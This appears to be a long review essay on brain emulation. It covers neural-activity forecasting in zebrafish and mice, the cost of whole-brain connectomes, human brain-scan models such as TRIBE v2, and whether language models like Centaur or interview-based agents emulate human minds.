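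Training a model first on the wrong animals made it worse. Duan and colleagues' mouse model scored 0.398 when trained from scratch, but between 0.290 and 0.338 when trained on zebrafish first. Even training on one zebrafish dataset before the other lowered the scores. When Immer and colleagues trained their video model first on eight other fish, its error was 0.0259, compared with 0.0257 without them. Adding about 14% more data from the same fish reduced the error to 0.0253.

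A newer model seems to transfer better. In *CAPT*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained a forecaster on recordings from eight mice and froze its core. For each new dataset, they fitted only a set of numbers describing each neuron and session. They report that the model forecast activity in other mice, zebrafish and worms better than POCO did. The improvement may come as much from a better design as from the mouse data, and some of what transfers may simply be the way calcium signals rise and fade. But the fitted numbers also contained information about the cells, since a simple classifier could use them alone to recognise the same worm neurons across datasets. With POCO's equivalent numbers, the classifier did little better than chance in the hardest test.

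*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02. This is not comparable to the similar-looking ZAPBench results, because the model predicts estimated spike probabilities rather than brightness.

### Two zebrafish wiring maps

The larval zebrafish now has a whole-brain connectome with molecular labels, which Harvard University and Google call Fish1. It comes from a seven-day-old fish and includes 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of nerve cells. Before slicing the brain, the team used a light microscope to find cells that carried a genetic label for excitatory or inhibitory neurons, then located the same cells in the electron microscope images. They identified 26,915 excitatory and 14,510 inhibitory cells, together about 22% of the total. Fly modellers have had to rely on software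 predictions for most of their information about which neurons are excitatory or inhibitory. Januszewski and Jain describe Fish1 as the first dataset to combine structure and molecular type across a whole vertebrate brain. In September 2026 they listed its main paper as upcoming.

According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page, the team filmed a six-day-old larva's brain activity during a range of behaviours, then mapped about 140,000 neurons and their synapses. Researchers can look up a neuron's activity and connections together, and follow signals from the sense organs to the muscles. The fish is probably the one in ZAPBench, since its age, the institutions and the methods all match.

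In principle, the zebrafish data avoid two of the main obstacles to simulating the MICrONS block, because few connections lead out of the mapped volume and the recording covers most of the brain. But the map is still a draft, and proofreaders expect to spend about 35 person-years on it, roughly as long as FlyWire took. Other laboratories can request the current version if they agree not to submit papers based on it before 1 December 2027. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra-Regions in the Whole Brain Vertebrate Connectome*, an early conference abstract from a fish with both wiring and activity data, reports loops of connected neurons at several scales, a structural finding that doesn't involve forecasting.

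### Does wiring improve the forecasts?

Nobody has yet published a test of this in a real zebrafish. The closest evidence comes from the simulated fish, where Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski had a language model write and repeatedly improve forecasting programs. They trained the programs on three patterns of visual motion and kept a fourth for testing.

Without information about the wiring, the best program beat standard forecasting methods on the three familiar patterns but failed on the fourth, which was new. The influence of each unit on the others also didn't match the real circuit. A second search limited the programs to a list of which units connect, but the list didn't include how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited. This search produced a model that worked on the new pattern and recovered the right signs and roughly the right strengths for the connections.

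This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theoretical work on combining a connectome with partial recordings. But the simulation was very favourable to the method, with 36 units, a perfect wiring list, known inputs and a measurement every millisecond. The real fish has about 140,000 neurons, its wiring map is unfinished, and the recordings provide one image every 0.9 seconds.

A fair test in the real fish would compare a model using the measured wiring with one using shuffled wiring, tune each separately, and score both on TAXIS. The shuffle should also preserve the distances between connected neurons. Nearby neurons are more likely to connect, so a connectome carries information about which cells are neighbours. That information already improves the video model's forecasts a little, and a connectome could improve forecasts just by supplying it.

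## The human brain: models trained on scans and the cost of a wiring map

Researchers cannot film the neurons of a living person the way they film those of a larval zebrafish. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, single-cell recordings from people come only from clinical settings and cover extremely small regions. Modellers who want data from the whole human brain therefore use scanners. Human wiring maps exist only for small pieces of tissue, and the cost of a complete map depends largely on how far software can replace human proofreaders.

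### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to build a predictive model of the human brain from scans. The team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the work. Stanford declined to say how much they are giving.

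Each volunteer will use a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and a wearable magnetoencephalography (MEG) helmet. The scanner has a much stronger magnet than the 3-tesla scanners in most hospitals, so it can resolve finer detail. The helmet detects the tiny magnetic fields that neurons' electrical currents produce outside the head. Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the helmet tracks activity by the millisecond, which fMRI cannot do, but locates it poorly.

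Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new kind of mental activity. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The team will then train a neural network on the recordings, test it on conditions left out of training and on other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that he also wants to predict the effects of disturbing a brain, for example where to intervene to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one.

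The Transmitter reported on the day of the announcement that questions remained about whether the project was feasible and scientifically useful. The demanding schedule requires about 140 hours from each volunteer, equivalent to 70 two-hour visits, and about 54 hours of recording every week for five years. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit anyone. The model's usefulness is harder to judge because it depends on how much of the brain's activity a scan preserves.

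### How many neurons share a voxel

An MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and produces one number for each block at each moment. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a sample of human cortex with about 16,000 neurons in roughly a cubic millimetre. If a voxel is a cube with sides of s millimetres, then

neurons per voxel ≈ 16,000 × s³.

| Side of voxel | Volume | Neurons in the voxel |
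|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 27 mm³ | 432,000 |
| 2 mm | 8 mm³ | 128,000 |
| 1 mm | 1 mm³ | 16,000 |
| 0.4 mm | 0.064 mm³ | about 1,000 |

Typical 3-tesla scanners show features 2 or 3 millimetres across, according to Medical Xpress (2023), while a specially built 7-tesla scanner at the University of California, Berkeley, can show features of 0.4 millimetres. Stanford describes the resolution of its 7-tesla scans as "millimeter", so each voxel probably combines the activity of thousands of neurons. A voxel in the cerebellum, where neurons are much more densely packed, contains many more.

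Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to leftward motion and the other half to rightward motion. The voxel will give the same reading for both directions, even though different neurons are active each time. The reading also doesn't show whether a few neurons fired rapidly or many fired slowly, or in what order they fired. MEG recovers some of the timing, but only for the combined field of large groups of neurons. Stanford's volunteers will use the two machines one after the other, so the model will have to combine responses from separate occasions.

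The Stanford team thinks a model could recover some of this lost detail. Its "super-resolution modeling hypothesis" is that a model trained to match fine-grained scans and rich behaviour will learn to represent brain activity in finer detail than the scans, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". Flyvis offers some support, since training on a task gave many of its neurons realistic responses. But flyvis started from measured wiring, and Stanford's model will have no neuron-level wiring map. A huge number of different activity patterns among a voxel's 16,000 neurons would also produce the same reading. The team could test the hypothesis by trying to predict recordings from the electrodes that doctors sometimes place in patients' brains.

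### What Meta's TRIBE models can predict

Meta's TRIBE v2 takes in video, sound and text and predicts the fMRI signal at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, as described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each point stands for nearly 800,000 of them on average.

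An earlier version of TRIBE v2, trained on four people, won the 2025 Algonauts contest for predicting brain scans. In the final round, which used films unlike those in its training data, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the recorded activity. Squaring that figure suggests they explained less than 5% of the variance. Unlike the mouse twin's scores, this one isn't corrected for noise, and fMRI recordings are very noisy. D'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE v2 is several times as accurate as linear models, which predict each point's activity as a weighted sum of features of the stimulus.

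TRIBE v2 can also make predictions for people outside its training data, so researchers can try out an experiment before booking a scanner. But without recordings from a person, it can predict only what that person's brain has in common with others. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity". University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses the term more strictly, for a model built from one specific person's brain and updated with new measurements. TRIBE v2's data averages less than an hour and a half per person. Stanford plans to collect about 100 times as much from each volunteer, which would make a model of an individual more realistic.

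d'Ascoli and colleagues tested whether TRIBE v2 could reproduce classic experiments. It predicted, for instance, that pictures of faces and of places would activate the regions known to respond to them. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that these tests did not cover some of the best-established maps in the brain. In the early visual cortex, neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and in the auditory cortex, neighbouring patches respond to similar pitches. TRIBE v2 uses visual features averaged across the picture, so there is good reason to doubt that it keeps track of position. A model could correctly predict activity in the brain's face region without having any information about where in the picture the face is.

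In *Noema*, Adeli (2026) describes a model that attempts the kind of prediction Yamins wants. Adeli, a member of the Stanford project, trained it separately on two sets of 7-tesla scans of people looking at images. The model can predict the visual brain's response to an image, or fill in the rest of a response when given part of it. To simulate a disturbance, a researcher changes the predicted activity in one region, and the model predicts how the other regions would respond. The results matched the correlations between regions in real scans better than those of a simple linear model did.

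However, correlations don't show which region drives which. If regions A and B both become more active when a person is alert, a model trained to fill in missing activity will predict high activity in B whenever given high activity in A, even if stimulating A would have no effect on B. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact, which is reasonable if researchers then test the best ones in people.

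More such models are coming. The Transmitter reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models of the brain will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta is funding a separate "Digital Brain Project", in which three universities will collect 7-tesla scans to study vision (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project*, 2026). Better scans may well improve predictions of scans, but Zanichelli and colleagues give scanning little space in their report because it lacks the detail that emulation needs.

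### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The MICrONS block is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses has a similar volume, but that is only about 0.00007% of a human brain. It comes from a woman's temporal cortex, and people have fully proofread just 104 of its neurons. The project took about a decade and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, according to PetaPixel's *Groundbreaking Images Reveal the Human Brain at Nanoscale Resolution* (2024). (A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.)

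The table scales these figures up. For proofreading, it uses the MICrONS consortium's rates of 100 to 1,000 edits per axon and 400 to 600 edits per person per week.

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Image data | Proofreading at MICrONS rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS block | 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 2 petabytes | 400 to 5,800 person-years |
| Mouse brain | about 500 mm³ | 70 million | 1,000 petabytes | 220,000 to 3.4 million person-years |
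| Human brain | about 1.4 million mm³ | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes | 280 million to 4 billion person-years |

The estimates for image data come from Zanichelli and colleagues and assume a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. They are consistent with the existing samples: multiplying the MICrONS data by 500 gives the mouse figure, and multiplying the human sample by 1.4 million gives about 2 million petabytes. PetaPixel's figure for a whole human brain is about half that. Storage may not be the worst problem, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI-based compression has shrunk such data by up to 128 times. The full 128-fold reduction would bring the data for a human brain down to roughly 16,000 to 22,000 petabytes.

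No plausible workforce could proofread a map of the human brain at these rates. Even a mouse brain map would need hundreds of thousands of person-years of proofreading, compared with 33 for the whole FlyWire map. Mouse neurons are also harder to proofread than fly neurons because they are larger and have more complicated shapes.

Current mouse projects cover much less than a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say they are aiming for volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Januszewski and Jain report that Google is helping to map a portion of the mouse brain, but they describe modelling all 86 billion human neurons as "out of reach". Not everyone in the field wants to make ever larger maps. Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, is setting up a service for smaller projects that compare brains or other tissues (The Transmitter,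 *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026).

### Estimates of the cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the plan's cost estimates were $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, which is at least 95% of the total. At $30,000 to $95,000 per person-year, that sum would pay for roughly the low end of the labour estimate in the table, but far less than the high end.

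The plan also assumes much faster imaging than MICrONS achieved. Wellcome expected 20 electron microscopes to image a whole mouse brain in about five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the MICrONS team's speed of about 2.5 microscope-years per cubic millimetre, the same brain would take about 1,250 microscope-years. Even at the speed Wellcome expected, a human brain would take about 280,000 microscope-years, so imaging one in a decade would require 28,000 microscopes.

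Zanichelli and colleagues instead estimate the inflation-adjusted cost per neuron, at about $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* connectome and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of their report, shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. It also marks budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as thresholds. The table below gives the total cost at different prices per neuron.

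| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

A price of $1 per neuron by 2030 looks very optimistic. The cost took about four decades to fall from $16,500 to $100, so it halved roughly every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. By Wellcome's figures, imaging alone costs $3 or $4 per mouse neuron, so the total would exceed $1 even if proofreading were free. The trend is also based on only three small animals, and neurons in mammals occupy more tissue. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but 2,800 times the volume, all of which has to be imaged.

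### How AI changes the cost

Software has done most of the work on recent maps, and better software could remove most of the remaining human labour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced important kinds of error at least tenfold. They believe that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. Google's PATHFINDER is a leading system, and Januszewski and Jain say the company recently made it faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to its training data.

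If proofreading a whole mouse brain cost no more than imaging it, Wellcome's estimate for a mouse connectome would fall from $7–21 billion to $400–600 million. That is below the $1 billion threshold and would make the project look large but ordinary by scientific standards. Scaling the reduced estimate by brain volume gives $1.1–1.7 trillion for a human brain, so a human map would also need far cheaper imaging.

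However, an error rate that is acceptable for a cubic millimetre may be too high for a whole brain. Suppose that an axon passes through 100 difficult spots and the software gets each one right 99% of the time. It will trace the whole axon correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a tenth as many errors, the figure rises to 90%, but it falls back to 37% if the axon crosses the brain and passes through 1,000 such spots. These numbers are invented, but some real axons do run from one end of the brain to the other. A single break in the tracing near the cell body can also separate the neuron from most of its output synapses.

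Expansion microscopy might reduce both costs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe light microscopes that have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, though not yet at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. Researchers can also make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode that lets software match fragments of the neuron even when there is a gap between them. The barcodes come from genes added while the animal is alive, so this method would be very hard to use throughout a person's brain.

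Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the best single AI chip they consider has 0.288 terabytes. Four to seven of these chips would have enough memory for a mouse brain, and a human brain at the same level of detail would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000. Companies that train large AI models could obtain that many, although passing signals between them would slow the simulation. The estimates also depend on simple neurons being good enough. A simulation that tracked neuromodulators or the chemistry inside each cell would need more memory.

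### Emulation's timetable and AI's

Most published dates for brain emulation are for small animals. The Allen Institute, where one of Zanichelli's co-authors works, cites an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains, or 2028 to 2033 counting from the report's publication in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture a brain of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

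These dates seem optimistic, given how current models perform. They depend on whether researchers can measure or infer the missing physiological data, and nobody has yet recorded a fly's whole brain at the level of single neurons. More funding could speed up the work, because the field is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

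A mouse or human emulation would take longer, even with a finished map. The largest recordings cover only about 1% of a mouse's neurons, so modellers would have to infer how the rest behave from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose first learning how to do this in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying the lessons to mammals. In people, modellers could check their inferences against little besides scans and recordings from a few electrodes. A volunteer could be scanned for many hours and donate their brain for mapping after death, but the scans would constrain only averages over thousands of neurons.

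Artificial intelligence has developed much faster than brain emulation. By late 2026, AI systems could do long programming jobs and original research in mathematics, while human brain emulation was still too far off for anyone to predict its date reliably. On this evidence, emulation will not be the first route to human-level AI, at least for most intellectual work. It may not be competitive later either. A human emulation would begin with one person's abilities, while AI developers can redesign their systems for the work they want done. Hanson expected emulations to transform the economy because their owners could copy them and perhaps run them faster than living brains, but AI systems already have these advantages.

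Supporters of emulation can reply that better AI will speed up brain mapping too. They are clearly right about tracing neurons. Wellcome estimates that a mouse map would be between about 24 and 106 times cheaper if proofreading were free. AI could also help design microscopes and choose which tissue to re-examine. It could help search for models that fit the recordings, as a language model did for the simulated zebrafish circuit.

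AI would help less with the physical work. Microscopes still have to photograph the tissue, although more machines would shorten the wait. Experiments on living brains are harder to speed up. A researcher studying how a mouse's synapses change over a month of learning has to wait a month, and better software cannot make a calcium indicator respond faster or let light pass through a skull. AI might help invent new recording methods, but someone would still have to build them and try them on animals.

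This reply also has a problem as a defense of emulation as a route to AI, because the more the plan depends on AI doing the science, the more capable that AI has to be before the emulation exists. AI could shorten the gap between advanced AI and the first human emulation without changing which comes first. The order might change if governments halted AI development for decades while brain research continued. But mapping would then have to rely on the AI tools that already existed, and costs would probably fall more slowly than the forecasts for 2030 assume.

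## Language models as low-fidelity emulations of human minds

Language models overtook brain emulation as a route to AI without using any brain data, but some writers think these models are already rough emulations of human minds. People wrote most of the text that the models learn to predict. On this view, a network that predicts the text well must approximate the processes that produced it, so it copies human minds from their behaviour alone.

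The online essay *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (emulated minds) takes the success of language models as a sign that neural networks can produce human-like thinking even with an architecture very unlike the brain's, but it proposes adding data from brain implants. Some contributors to LessWrong go further and argue that enough training on text forces a network to simulate minds, and that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind.

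Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, rejects the comparison in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He thinks it would be surprising if language models thought like people, because they are trained on a different and harder task than being a person. The pseudonymous writer janus takes a position in between. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, janus calls such a model a "simulator" because sampling from its predictions one step at a time generates new text. A simulator can simulate many characters without being any of them.

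The emulation claim needs three premises:

- Predicting a person's text well requires a process like the one that wrote it.
- Text records enough of people's thinking for a network to learn that process.
- The copy survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and a different method.

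Yudkowsky is right about perfect prediction, but no network predicts perfectly. For ordinary prose, following the writer's reasoning may be the most efficient way to predict the next sentence. His example shows that a predictor can work differently from the writer, but it doesn't show that it will.

People also use the word "predictor" to dismiss the idea that a language model could resemble a mind. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that prediction describes how a language model learns, and that human brains also learn by prediction, though they predict sensations rather than tokens (words or parts of words). If so, we can infer little from the training task about what either system does once it has learned. Many different programs can produce the same outputs, as the worm brain that walked a fly's body illustrated, so only evidence about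 particular models can settle whether they resemble minds.

### What text leaves out

People never write down most of their thoughts, and they revise the ones they do. Text also contains little about skills that people can't put into words, such as keeping their balance. Defenders of the emulation view reply that a network can infer causes it never observes directly, much as it can learn about three-dimensional objects from flat pictures.

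Language models seem to pick up some human habits of quick thinking. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, chatbots that answer at once tend to use the same mental shortcuts as people, while prompting them to reason step by step makes them work more like a person thinking slowly. But this shows only that their answers are similar. Few writers describe how they arrived at a snap judgement, so a model may make the same mistake through a different process.

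### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to turn a language model into a model of the mind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a publicly released language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

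The training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as a transcript containing the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next. Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript.

For testing, the team held back 10% of the participants. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood:

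NLL = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ,

where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. The baselines were Llama without the extra training and a set of cognitive models, each of which psychologists had designed for a particular kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
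| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made (e⁻⁰·⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64). Llama's typical probability was 56% and the cognitive models' was 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the improvement was modest. The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each person separately, and here they were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

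The logic result is weaker than it looks. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions also had five, giving every answer the same probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues also found signs that Centaur had learned more than which options people choose. People tend to respond more slowly when several options seem equally good, and Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it, although its training covered only the choices. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people reading sentences better than Llama's did, but the correlation was only 0.007 higher on average, which is very weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

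### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

In all of these tests, Centaur saw a real person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. A model can do this well and still behave nothing like a person when it has to make all the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task in which one of two options pays off more often for 50 trials, after which the odds reverse. Suppose someone picks the first option 55 times and then switches to the second for good. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once, at the switch, but it will never switch if it plays the game itself.

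They then had Centaur play, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. After the reversal it switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had stopped being rewarded. Untuned Llama predicted choices in this task less accurately than Centaur but behaved more normally when it played. "Normal" here meant behaving like a simple simulated learner, so the result is weaker evidence about people than the team's other two tests.

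One of these was the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur had trained on this task but did not show the effect. The other was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was new to Centaur. Players must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by dropping a correct one.

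Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. In a task that separates planning from habit, the simulated players varied as people do, with some planning, some following habit and some mixing the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), otherwise a critique, uses this variation as its example of a human-like pattern of errors. The two teams measured different things, so both sets of results can be correct. Together they suggest that Centaur can match a summary of behaviour while missing the effect that an experiment was designed to reveal.

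### Shortcuts in the transcripts

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, two other critics, Xie and Zhu, traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous one.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University removed or replaced the instructions in four experiments. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four, and it beat them on two when only the choices were left. When Liu and Ding inserted a false instruction to press J every time, Centaur did not follow it. They concluded that it doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

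The false instruction is a poor test of understanding because Centaur was meant to predict the participant, and the rest of the transcript still showed a real participant pressing other keys. A sensible observer would infer that this person was ignoring the instruction. Liu and Ding's other conditions are more informative, although Centaur did best with the full transcript. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks do not refute the wider research programme but are enough to "shift the burden of proof".

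A larger test has since answered part of the criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and used eight of them to test what happens when parts of the transcript are missing. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL before removal).

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If removing the instructions worsens the score from 0.44 to 0.48, R is 0.213/0.253, or 0.84, which means the model has kept 84% of its advantage over guessing.

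That is also the average Oh and Gobet found across 27 experiments when they removed the instructions. When they instead cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced what people saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12, so the models did worse than guessing. With only the past choices left, R was −0.26. The models therefore depend heavily on the content of the experiment. Xie and Zhu's result held up in the two sequential tasks they had studied, but was not typical.

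Oh and Gobet also found that size hardly mattered in familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur. In 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, both before and after the psychology training. This is some of the better evidence for the emulation claim, because it suggests that learning more from text helps a model predict people in new situations. The psychology training transferred less well. Only three of the 14 trained models predicted the new experiments better than the best model not trained on Psych-101.

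### Prediction without explanation

Some psychologists would not accept Centaur as a model of the mind even if it predicted behaviour perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks the most basic limits of human thought and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Oh and Gobet are milder, treating such models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, which psychologists can use as a benchmark for a proper theory.

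Centaur's makers had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. Their closest thing to a reply is a different kind of model, CORE, which Binz and Schulz (2026) present in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They now call Centaur a "black-box" model and accept that fitting choices well is necessary but not sufficient. CORE is a stack of simple memories. At each step, a memory fades a little, predicts its next input and stores only the difference between the prediction and what arrived. CORE has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur and learned nothing from ordinary text.

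Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may favour CORE because it had trained on other sessions from the same experiments, and some of those experiments were probably new to Centaur. Binz and Schulz also ran CORE as a simulated participant, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies reported in people. It did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects, probably because those tasks draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

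CORE is strong evidence against the premise that good prediction requires a process like a person's. Two models whose internal workings have almost nothing in common can both predict the same choices well, and at most one of them can closely resemble the brain. But CORE's weakness on language tasks suggests that a language model gains from text much of the background knowledge that people bring to an experiment.

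Centaur may be useful regardless of how it works. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments that used 25 copies of Centaur at a time as simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Centaur's training data contains almost no information about who the participants were. To imitate a particular person, researchers usually give a language model information about that person and ask it to answer as that person would. Judging the result takes some care, because a model can be right about a group as a whole without having any information about its individual members.

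Suppose 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question, and two models predict their answers without any information about individuals. The first predicts yes for 60 people chosen at random. It gets the group's split exactly right but matches only 52% of individual answers on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second predicts yes for everybody. It matches 60% of individual answers but gets the group's split badly wrong, because it predicts unanimity.

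People's own inconsistency complicates the scoring further. Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 80% of occasions. If asked twice, they will give the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that matches this person 68% of the time does as well as their own earlier answer, although the raw score looks mediocre. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat themselves. This comparison is fair, but a model can score higher than the person's own consistency, since one that always said yes for this person would be right 80% of the time.

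Models already predict the opinions of groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained without individual records. In 84.3% of cases, it correctly predicted the direction in which a group's opinions differed, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6%, so the model was accurate mostly because groups within a country tend to answer alike.

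### Agents built from interviews

In 2024 Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues announced that they had built AI agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents' reported accuracy was 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this meant that the agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, not that the agents got 85% of the answers right.

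The team has since rerun the study with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The revised paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), gives much fuller comparisons. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and views. Participants also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then put each person's information into the model's prompt, leaving out the answers to some questions, and asked the model to answer those questions as that person would.

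The table shows the results for 150 survey questions. The third column gives each score divided by participants' own consistency. The last column shows each method's improvement over a rule that gives everybody the most common answer, as a share of the gap between that rule's score and participants' own consistency.

| Information used | Answers matched | Relative to own consistency | Distance covered |
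|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The relative scores make the predictions look better than they are, because even a rule that treats everybody the same reaches 75%. The last column is more informative, and shows that demographic facts help very little in predicting an individual, while an interview helps a good deal. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a short interview may be nearly as good.

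Some of the success comes from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly stated the answer to about one question in ten even though the team had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For roughly another four in ten, the interview contained information the model could reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A well-informed stranger who had read the interview could make the same inference, so it is evidence that the model has information about the person, not that it has copied how they think.

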